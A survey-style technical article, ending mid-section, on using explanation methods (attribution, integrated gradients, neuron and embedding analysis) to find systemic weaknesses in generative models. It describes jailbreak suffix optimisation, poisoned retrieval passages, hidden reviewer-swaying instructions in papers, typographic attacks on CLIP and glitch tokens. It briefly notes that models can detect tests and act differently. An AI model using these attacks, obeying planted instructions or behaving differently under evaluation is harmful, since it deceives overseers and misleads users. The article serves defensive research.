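# Explaining the decisions of generative AI models to find systemic vulnerabilities: methods and limitations

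## What is explained, and what counts as a systemic vulnerability

Generative AI models are neural networks that produce text, images, audio or computer code in response to an input, usually a written prompt. Engineers choose the architecture and training procedure, but nobody writes the rules by which the network turns an input into an output. Training produces those rules as billions of numerical weights, and it produces weaknesses along with useful abilities. For example, a chatbot may answer a harmful request once the user disguises it, or reproduce a private document from its training data.

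Developers look for such weaknesses mostly by sending inputs to the model and judging its outputs. Other research tries to explain why a model produced a particular output, and uses the explanation to work out where else the model will fail. An explanation relates the output to the input or to the model's internal state, or accounts for it in words. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) surveys nearly 70 works that apply explanations to safety problems. It sorts their methods by where researchers look for the cause: the training process, the prompt, the network's internal computations, or the reasons the model writes out.

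### How a model computes an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands in a large model. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer, whose layers have two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. A small network known as a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the two steps (leaving out some rescaling) as additions to a running vector h:

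h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vector of every position it can draw on, which in most chatbots means the current position and those before it. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's information the head adds to the running vector h. Every part of every layer only adds to h, so the final vector is the original one plus all the contributions. Investigators can therefore ask how much each component contributed to an output. The contributions are not independent causes, though, because what a later layer adds depends on what earlier layers have added.

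Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input. They change with every prompt, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. Most explanation methods that examine a model's internals work on activations.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

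The operator chooses T, the temperature. If there were only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. A sampling program draws one token at random according to the tokens' probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a refusal in one run and a harmful answer in the next.

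*Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) describes the three phases of training that usually produce a chatbot's weights. Pre-training teaches the network to predict text from a very large collection. Instruction tuning then adapts it to carry out requests, and alignment tuning uses human ratings or examples to make its answers helpful and harmless. The network learns to refuse dangerous requests largely during alignment tuning, after it has already learned the dangerous material.

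Many image generators use diffusion instead. Training adds noise to pictures step by step and teaches a network to reverse the process. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and gradually removes it, guided by an encoding of the user's text.

### What there is to explain

A spam filter sorts a message into one of two classes, so an explanation of its decision has to account for only one bit. Schneider points out that a generated text or image contains thousands to millions of bits and involves a separate decision for each of its aspects. For example, a 300-token reply drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to about 4,700 bits. The model draws each token based on the ones before it, using thousands of activations at every layer and position.

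"Why did the model write this?" is too broad a question to answer. Investigators instead ask about a contrast, such as why the model refused rather than complied, and choose a number to measure it. This may be the share of sampled replies that comply, or the difference in score between a token that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer. But most methods for tracing a computation through a network explain a single token, and Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as still hard to explain. An explanation of a reply's first word may therefore do little to explain an error two hundred words later.

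### Systemic vulnerabilities

A systemic vulnerability is a weakness rooted in what a model has learned, so it recurs across a class of inputs and someone can exploit it on purpose. A single wrong output, by contrast, can be an accident of sampling. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) similarly distinguish individual failures from systematic ones in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*. They define a systematic failure as a pattern with a plain-language description general enough to generate new examples.

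Most explanatory work has addressed six kinds of vulnerability. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model processes, such as a web page or an email, and the model carries them out. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Memorised training data are passages, sometimes private or copyrighted, that a model can reproduce from its training set. Malfunctioning tokens are vocabulary entries that cause erratic output, typically because they rarely appeared in training. Repeatable factual errors are false statements that a model repeats however the question is worded.

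Whether factual errors count as systemic vulnerabilities is debatable. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, lists prompt injection, backdoor poisoning and data extraction, but leaves out inaccuracy that arises without an attacker. However, an attacker can exploit an error that recurs reliably. If a coding model keeps recommending a nonexistent software package, for example, anyone can publish malicious code under that name.

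### Why testing outputs is not enough

Testing every possible input is impractical even when the inputs are very short. Suppose a backdoor responds to one particular sequence of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take about four years. A fourth token raises the time to roughly 200,000 years. These estimates assume that one test per sequence is enough and that the tester would recognise the bad behaviour.

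Common weaknesses are much easier to catch. If one prompt in a thousand fails, 3,000 random prompts will miss the weakness only about 5% of the time. A million random attempts have about one chance in 125 million of finding the single three-token trigger. Testers therefore rely on heuristics to choose inputs, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testing outputs alone is unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors that the usual test sets miss.

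Barez and colleagues add two problems that more computing power would not solve. Two models can give identical answers on a test even though one relies on a shortcut that fails under new conditions. Models can also detect signs of a test and behave differently, so a test that finds no problems is weak evidence of how they behave in use.

### From one failure to the next

The alternative is to learn more from each failure. An investigator observes a failure, explains it, and uses the explanation to predict which other inputs will fail. The investigator then intervenes to confirm the cause, makes a repair, and tests again. For security, an explanation is useful when it predicts previously unseen failures. If it fits only the cases used to build it, it doesn't help the defender find failures beyond those that testing had already revealed.

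Tong and colleagues carried out the early part of this sequence on CLIP, a network that encodes text and images as vectors and that many image generators use to process prompts. They reasoned that if CLIP gives nearly the same vector to two sentences with different meanings, a generator that depends on it must get at least one of them wrong. Their system searched collections of sentences for such pairs, used a second text encoder to check that the meanings differed, and kept the 150 pairs with the closest CLIP vectors. It then asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to identify the general types of failure behind these pairs. GPT-4 returned 14, including failures to register negation and to tell "a few" from "many".

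To test whether the descriptions predicted further failures, GPT-4 wrote 82 new pairs from each one. For 12 of the 14 descriptions, at least half the new pairs also got nearly identical vectors. People who inspected pictures from five image generators found errors on 80.0% of the new pairs, against 20.5% for a baseline. The most telling result came from a control in which the researchers withheld the collected failures and asked language models to guess. The models named 2 of the 14 types, and their descriptions produced successful pairs only 29.3% of the time. Any claim of this sort needs such a control, and this one shows that the evidence from CLIP contributed something that general knowledge did not supply.

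The study does not identify a cause. "Ignores negation" describes a pattern in CLIP's vectors but does not specify which part of the network loses the information, so it gives little guidance for a repair. Correlation alone is not enough to find that part. For example, a probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, might separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. The activations would then contain the information, but the model might not use it when it refuses. To test whether it does, investigators change the activations while the model runs and record what happens to the output.

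Barez and colleagues describe two such tests. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it weakens the behaviour. They score necessity as one minus the ratio of performance after removal to performance before. If a model refused 90 of 100 harmful requests before the removal and 9 after, the score would be 0.9. A component is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the investigator replaces all activations outside it with those from a reference run. The investigator also needs control tasks, because damage that ruins all of a model's output also stops its refusals.

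In practice, explanations seldom pass testing cleanly. The same survey estimates that the components researchers identify typically account for 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. Networks also often have redundant pathways that keep a behaviour going after the main one is removed. Repairs based on incomplete explanations have the same limitation. Lee and colleagues list several types of repair that build on explanations, such as shifting activations during use, adjusting single neurons and editing weights. But confirming the cause of a behaviour does not guarantee control over it, so the model has to be tested again after the repair.

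### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can persuade people and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the output. They argue that people can judge only plausibility, because anyone who could recognise the true process would not need an explanation.

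An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of the input as the supposed reasons for each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model worked. In security work, such an explanation would lead a defender to fix the wrong thing.

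Nobody can observe faithfulness directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess it with proxy measures that rest on different assumptions, so results can vary with the task and the model. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that existing tests of the explanations models write themselves look only at outputs, and so check only whether a model's statements agree with one another. A model could pass these tests with consistent explanations that are unrelated to its computation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training models on human ratings could discourage faithful self-explanation.

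Jacovi and Goldberg think a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never exist, because any explanation simplifies the model and must be wrong on some inputs. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space. This is sensible for most purposes but less adequate for security, where an attacker can search for the regions in which the explanation does not match the model. Using the explanation to predict new failures partly addresses this problem, because it tests the explanation on inputs that were not used to produce it. However, accurate predictions do not prove that an explanation is faithful, since the CLIP descriptions predicted well without identifying any mechanism.

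### Levels of access

Which explanations an investigator can attempt depends on what the developer opens to inspection. Casper and colleagues distinguish four levels.

| Access | What the investigator can use | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the investigator's choice and the resulting outputs | Varying a prompt and comparing outputs; asking the model for its reasons |
| Grey-box | Limited internal information, such as token probabilities | Measuring small effects of a prompt change before the output itself changes |
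| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with the option of further training | Probing activations, tracing computations, intervening on them |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, internal test results | Following a failure back to the data or to a choice in development |

Another proposed arrangement would let outsiders run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy its weights. This would give auditors most of what white-box access offers while the developer keeps control of the model. However, as of January 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading commercial systems had relied on black-box access and limited documentation.

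Black-box results show how a system actually behaves, an advantage that *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sets out in arguing that auditors should have at least black-box access. An explanation based on the system's internals may be unfaithful. The two kinds of access can also be used in sequence. Tong and colleagues found their patterns in the vectors of CLIP's text encoder, then checked them with ordinary prompts on Midjourney and DALL-E, commercial generators whose internals they did not need to see.

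## Which parts of the input drove the output (from 2013)

Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. The parts may be pixels for an image classifier, or tokens or documents for a language model. In security work, the scores might show which words of a jailbreak kept the model from refusing, so a defender could look for the same trick in other prompts. Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers in the 2010s and later adapted them to text.

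### Gradients and deletions

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a model simple enough to read directly. Suppose the score S for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels in an image I:

S(I) = w·I + b

The size of each weight in w then shows how much the matching pixel matters. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but for very small changes to one particular image I₀ it behaves almost like one, with the weights

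w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes it for every pixel in a single backward pass through the layers. Simonyan and colleagues displayed the size of the gradient at each pixel as a picture called a saliency map.

The maps contained information about where objects were. The network had learned from 1.2 million images labelled by class but not by object position. A program that used the network's maps to draw boxes around objects had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 competition. The winning system, which had learned from position labels, had an error rate of 29.9%.

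A more direct test is to remove part of the input and see how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) by covering portions of an image and recording changes in the classifier's output. Deletion requires a separate run for every part, but it works without access to a model's internals. In *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to models that outsiders can access only through a developer's interface. Their program makes many small edits to a prompt, measures how much each edit changes the output, and fits a linear model whose coefficients score each word's influence. They report stable scores on GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and Llama 3.1, which newer models have long since surpassed.

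Gradients and deletions both fail in a very simple case. Imagine that either of two trigger words is enough to make a model comply with a harmful request. Let x₁ and x₂ equal 1 when the corresponding word is present and 0 when it is absent, and let F be the share of replies that comply:

F(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

With both words in the prompt, F(1, 1) = 1. Deleting either word changes nothing, since F(0, 1) and F(1, 0) are also 1. The gradient is 0 for both words because F is flat wherever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. A defender who relied on either method would conclude that neither word mattered, although the model complies only because of them. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) illustrate this problem with a similar small network in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* and call it saturation. Saturation is likely to affect real jailbreaks, since a prompt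 that repeats a false excuse several times may still work after any one of the repetitions is deleted.

### Sharing out the credit

The Shapley value, a rule that economists use to divide a shared cost, avoids this failure by considering every combination of parts. It adds the parts to an empty input in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the output when it arrives. For n parts that together form a set T, the score of part i is

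φ(i) = Σ [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R) ]

where the sum runs over every subset R of T that leaves out i, and v(R) is the output when the input contains only R. In the example, whichever trigger word comes first raises F from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in half the orders, so each scores 0.5. The drawback is the cost. An input with 200 parts has 2²⁰⁰ subsets, so in practice programs sample a small number of random orders and accept some error.

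Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, got around saturation using gradients alone. Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in each part:

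IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the two trigger words, the baseline is (0, 0) and the points on the line are (α, α), where F = min(1, 2α). The gradient for each word is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. Each word therefore scores (1 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.5. The method detects the influence of both words because the line includes points where changing either word still changes F.

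The two scores add up to 1, which is exactly the difference between F(1, 1) and F(0, 0). This property, called completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general:

Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness also helps developers check the calculation, since computers approximate the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise using more points if the error is larger. With 20 points in the example, nine of the gradients equal 1 (if the program counts the gradient at the kink as 0), so each word scores 0.45 and the total is 0.90. With 100 points, the total is 0.98.

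However, completeness fixes only the total, not how to divide it among the inputs. For example, F = min(x₁, x₂) is high only when both inputs are high, like a jailbreak whose two components work only together. If the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the whole change to x₁, because x₁ is smaller than x₂ everywhere on the line between them. The Shapley value assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. But setting x₂ to 0 would also reduce F to 0, so a defender who relied on integrated gradients would overlook a component the attack needs.

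A poor choice of baseline can also distort the scores. For example, tiny adversarial changes to a picture of a microscope can push its score for "elephant" to zero. If the altered picture were then used as the baseline for explaining an "elephant" prediction, the attribution would contain traces of those changes. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used a baseline that replaced each word's vector with zeros, which correspond to no real word but worked well in practice.

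Even so, the method exposed real faults. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, it showed that the name "Charles" counted as evidence of a yes/no question, a minor example of a learned shortcut that recurs across inputs. In a network that predicted the activity of chemicals, several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the architecture, which didn't fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. In both cases the scores helped because a person could see that they made no sense.

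### From one score to generated text

A text generator chooses one token at a time, so when Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a translation system, they attributed the probability of each output token separately. The German "Morgen", for instance, got most of its score from the English "morning". For a long reply, this produces hundreds of maps, one for each output token. Much of each map may explain why the token was grammatical or on topic, which is little help to someone asking why it was wrong.

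Contrastive attribution, which Yin and Neubig introduced for language models in 2022, narrows the question. The investigator picks the wrong token that the model wrote and a better one that it could have written, then attributes the difference between their scores:

Δz = z(wrong) − z(right)

Anything in the input that supports both tokens equally cancels out. An input token with a positive score pushed the model towards the error, and one with a negative score pushed it towards the better choice.

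In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), Tan, Zhang and colleagues tested how well this works on ordinary mistakes. They collected 926 failures on four standard benchmarks from open models with at most 4 billion parameters. They computed the scores with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes Δz backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs to each layer in turn.

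Most of the failures never reached this stage, because each needed a suitable pair of tokens. Four language models proposed the token at which the reply first went wrong, and human annotators checked the proposals. The researchers then looked for a replacement token that would correct the reply, but found none for about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share with a usable token pair |
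|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step work with software tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Solving mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

Among the usable cases, the input scores alone revealed a cause for most failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. They did much worse on MATH, where many errors stayed unexplained even after the researchers traced influence through the model's internal states. In a closer analysis of 57 cases, which excluded GAIA2, the input scores were uninformative in 23. The method was therefore informative for most of the usable cases, but these were a minority of the failures, and the selection favoured failures with one clear turning point.

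The most common fault was giving too little weight to a relevant part of the prompt. For instance, a user asked for a travel itinerary in a Shakespearean style without any commas, and the smallest model soon wrote a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction counted strongly against that choice in a larger model from the same family, but not in the smallest one.

Tan and colleagues also tested their scores on 60 failures by masking the highest-scoring input tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took 1.7 tokens on average with their relevance propagation method and 3.7 with plain gradients. In the itinerary case, plain gradients gave the highest scores to words such as "Japan", while relevance propagation picked out the ban on commas. The test shows that the high-scoring tokens influenced the choice, although the model may still write a different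 wrong token after they are masked.

Whether a map explains a failure is partly a matter of judgement. Before two annotators discussed their criteria, they agreed in only 47 to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards they agreed in 88% of the coding cases, the only ones for which Tan and colleagues report a second measurement. None of the failures came from an attack. The method might suit jailbreaks better, since the first token of a refusal and the first token of an answer form an obvious pair. But a jailbreak that works gradually over a long conversation has no single turning point, and Tan and colleagues leave errors that build up over several steps to future work.

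### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Attribution is more immediately useful when a model answers from documents. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages and inserts them into the prompt. An attacker who can add to the searchable collection can plant false statements or hidden instructions in it. When someone notices a bad answer, a defender wants to know which of perhaps 200 passages caused it.

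*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) calls this task context traceback and describes how saturation interferes with it. Suppose a malicious passage instructs the model to output a certain release date, and a legitimate passage gives the same date. Removing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so a deletion test misses the malicious passage. Testing each passage alone fails when the answer follows from two passages together. Asking the model to cite its sources is also unreliable, because an attacker can inject an instruction to cite the wrong ones.

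TracLLM reduces the computation needed for Shapley-style scores by searching in stages. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it divides them into ten groups of 20, scores each group as a single passage, and keeps the best five groups. It then splits those in half and repeats, reaching individual passages in at most six rounds of scoring. Wang and colleagues also average only the largest changes a passage produces, for example the top 20%, because a passage may matter only in combination with certain others, and averaging over all combinations would dilute its influence. On a set of questions attacked with PoisonedRAG, a method for planting false passages, TracLLM found 89% of the planted texts.

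The search still takes over 100 seconds per answer. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that takes about ten seconds. It uses the model's attention weights, which show how strongly the tokens of the answer drew on each token of the context. Averaging all the weights in a passage works poorly because only a few tokens in an influential passage receive much attention, so the method averages only the highest ones. Saturation is a problem here too, because attention is divided when several passages could each produce the answer. To reduce this effect, the method repeats the analysis on random subsets of the passages, which are less likely to include several of those passages at once.

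On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, 95% of the passages AttnTrace identified were malicious, and it found 95% of the malicious passages. Both figures were 80% for TracLLM. AttnTrace also located instructions hidden in research papers to make an AI reviewer write a positive review. In 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found such instructions in papers by researchers from 14 universities.

These results are easier to trust than most claims about attribution because the researchers planted the malicious passages and knew which ones the method should find. AttnTrace also withstood an attack designed to evade it, but its developers designed that attack themselves. When a defender cannot inspect the model that gave the bad answer, Wang and colleagues propose running AttnTrace on an open model instead, but the scores then apply to that model, which may have relied on different passages. Even an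 accurate trace only identifies the malicious passage. Deleting that passage stops one attack but does not prevent the model from following instructions in other documents.

### Gradients as a tool for attackers

The gradients behind saliency maps also make it possible to search for inputs that break a model. Simonyan and colleagues described the basic procedure in the same paper, for a harmless purpose. To see what a network had learned about a class, they kept its weights fixed and repeatedly adjusted an image in the direction that raised the score for that class. They solved

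max over I of S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where the second term keeps the pixel values small. Training uses gradients to change the weights until the outputs fit the data. Here the gradients change the input until the output fits a target, and an attacker can choose any target.

Text is harder to search than images because tokens are discrete and can't be changed in small steps. A gradient can still suggest replacements, and a program can then run the model to see which of them work. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used such a search to find short sequences, called triggers, that caused the same error on almost any input. Nobody had planted these triggers, unlike those of a backdoor. One target model judged whether a second sentence follows from a first. On pairs where it does, adding a trigger cut the model's accuracy from 89.94% to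 0.55%. The triggers also worked on other models, and they helped explain the failures by confirming that models had learned shortcuts from quirks in the training data.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. They optimised a suffix, usually meaningless to a human reader, that made open models comply with such requests when added to the end. The suffixes also worked on several commercial chatbots whose weights they had not seen, though much less often on some than on others. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore did not fully protect it from attacks developed using other models' gradients.

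An attacker can tolerate inaccurate gradients better than a defender, because the attacker tests each candidate token by running the model. If a token turns out to be useless, the attacker wastes one run and tries the next candidate. A defender who reads a saliency map as an explanation won't catch its errors unless they test it too.

### Tests that shook trust in attribution

Testing an attribution is difficult because nobody knows the correct scores for a real network. The usual check removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the output falls. But the resulting image may look like nothing the network saw in training, and the output may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated such artefacts from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they derived their method from properties that any attribution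 ought to have.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a test that does not require the correct answer. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps each time. The test assumes that a map that explains what a network has learned must change when that learning is gone. Plain gradients passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant popular for its sharp pictures, produced nearly the same maps after the later layers had become random. It acted more like an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the classifier. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result because the method multiplies by the input, which tends to keep the object's outline visible. A map that fails the test gives little information about the later layers, though passing does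 not make a map faithful.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations reveal misleading cues that image classifiers were trained to rely on. The methods were ineffective when the person examining the model did not already know which cue to look for, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some attribution maps also indicated that a model relied on a cue when it did not. The experiments covered particular methods and image models, so the results may not hold for text. But they weaken the case for using attribution to discover vulnerabilities that a defender doesn't yet suspect. Attribution remains more useful for checking a specific suspicion.

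The most general objection is mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) covers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley-style scores. A method is linear if, when one model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. The theorems also assume that the model could be any of a fairly rich set of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, in some cases the scores are no better than random guessing for predicting how the output will respond to a change in the input.

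Two models with a single input, x, show why. F(x) = x/2 rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 1. G rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls to 0.5 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires that x get a score of 0.5 at x = 1 in both models, because both outputs changed by 0.5 in total. Yet a slightly larger x raises F and lowers G, so someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether increasing x will raise or lower the output.

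The theorems concern the worst case. They rule out a guarantee that holds for every model without further evidence, but they are compatible with the good results of TracLLM and of any other method that performs well on the models people actually use. They do not cover plain gradients, because plain gradients are not complete. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change, but it may give no information about the effect of a larger one, as in the example of the two trigger words.

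Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model repeatedly. For the two trigger words, this takes four prompts: one with neither word, one with each word alone and one with both. The results show that either word is enough, which a defender could not learn from the gradient or by deleting one word at a time. With 20 suspicious words, there are about a million combinations, so a defender has to choose which to test first. Attribution scores can help with that choice even when they would be unreliable as the final explanation.

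## Weaknesses found in single neurons and tokens (from 2021)

Attribution scores show which parts of an input influenced an output, but not what the network did with them. To find that out, researchers began to examine the network's smallest parts. In a transformer's MLP, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the running vector h and passes it through a nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation, a. The neuron then adds its own fixed output vector w, multiplied by a, to the running vector:

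h′ = h + a·w

Tokens are another natural unit to examine, because the model stores a separate vector, called an embedding, for every entry in its vocabulary.

Researchers came to think that most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret individually. Even so, studying single neurons and tokens has explained several failures well enough to predict new ones.

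### Written labels that override a picture

CLIP has an image encoder as well as the text encoder in which Tong and colleagues found failures. OpenAI trained the two together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a picture, a program compares the picture's vector with those of several candidate labels and picks the closest. CLIP itself generates nothing, but image generators such as Stable Diffusion use its text encoder.

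Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, inspected neurons in the image encoder. For each neuron, they collected the pictures that activated it most strongly. They also used gradients to construct pictures that would activate it, much as Simonyan and colleagues had done for whole classes. Many neurons in the last layers responded to a subject in any form. One responded to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man.

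If an object and its written name activate the same neuron, later computations receive much the same signal from both, so a label written on a picture should be able to override what the picture shows. When Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "iPod" on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The news site The Decoder describes a similar case in which CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note in the photograph.

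This prediction did not require knowing about the neurons. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had already noticed that it was learning to read. He proposed the attack after the team found that CLIP used text to classify pictures, according to Goh and colleagues' list of contributions. A neuron for finance provided a better test. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's announcement of the work, describes it as responding to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. Someone who knew only that CLIP could read would have had little reason to try this.

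OpenAI published its inspection tools but announced no fix. The neurons' broad responses also help CLIP recognise sketches and cartoons, so removing the neurons would probably make it less useful. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes similar neurons in a language model that captions images. Changing their activations could remove concepts from the captions.

### Tokens that barely appeared in training

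In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to vocabulary entries that made language models behave erratically. A model asked to repeat one of these "glitch tokens" might produce an unrelated word or garbled text. Many of the tokens were usernames or fragments of them.

The cause lies in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build its vocabulary separately from the model, using a smaller collection of text. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, repeatedly merges fragments that often occur next to each other into a new token. If a string is common in the tokenizer's text but rare in the model's training text, it gets a token whose embedding the model hardly learns. Byte-pair encoding also keeps the intermediate fragments, some of which almost never occur on their own.

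Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for such tokens automatically by inspecting the embeddings. A model has an output embedding for each token, which it uses to calculate the token's score as the next token. Each training step pushes the embeddings of wrong answers away from the model's average output vector. Tokens that are never the right answer all receive similar pushes, so their embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take a set R of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and average their output embeddings E:

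u = (1/|R|) × Σ E(i), summed over the tokens i in R

They then measure how far each token's embedding points away from this average:

C(i) = 1 − E(i)·u / (‖E(i)‖ ‖u‖)

An embedding that points in the same direction as u has a distance of 0, and one at right angles to it has a distance of 1. A low distance suggests that the token is under-trained. Many models have separate input embeddings, and for these Land and Bartolo use the length of the input embedding instead. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, so the input embedding of a token that never appears in training shrinks towards zero.

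They tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that would lead a model to repeat any normal token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. To see how many this missed, they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo, a model with public training data, and confirmed 191. Testing only the most suspicious 2% (993 tokens) had confirmed 175, about 92% as many. The indicators also closely followed how often each token appeared in OLMo's training data.

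| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 639 | 32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 151,646 | 2,968 | 2,047 |

Comparing GPT-NeoX with OLMo comes close to a controlled experiment on the cause. Both models use the same tokenizer, but GPT-NeoX was trained on the text its developers used to build the tokenizer, while OLMo was trained on other data. OLMo has almost 18 times as many confirmed tokens. The explanation predicts a difference in this direction, although the models also differ in other ways.

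Land and Bartolo also used the explanation to predict failures in models whose embeddings they could not inspect. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and some open models use one of them, so they took suspicious tokens from those open models and tested them on OpenAI's models. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed on many of these tokens. For Anthropic's Claude 2.1, they picked long tokens that were fragments of longer ones, and some of these caused errors. None caused errors in the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer.

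Developers can prevent most of these failures by building the tokenizer from text that resembles the model's training data and by checking the embeddings after a small trial run. Once a model is deployed, they can filter known bad tokens out of its inputs. Land and Bartolo warn that attackers could use under-trained tokens to get around a model's safety training. Their tests measured only whether a model could produce the tokens, so they do not show how serious that risk is.

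### Repeating a single word

In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word many times could make it stop repeating and output memorised training text. A developer could block such requests, but without knowing the cause, could not tell which other inputs would have the same effect.

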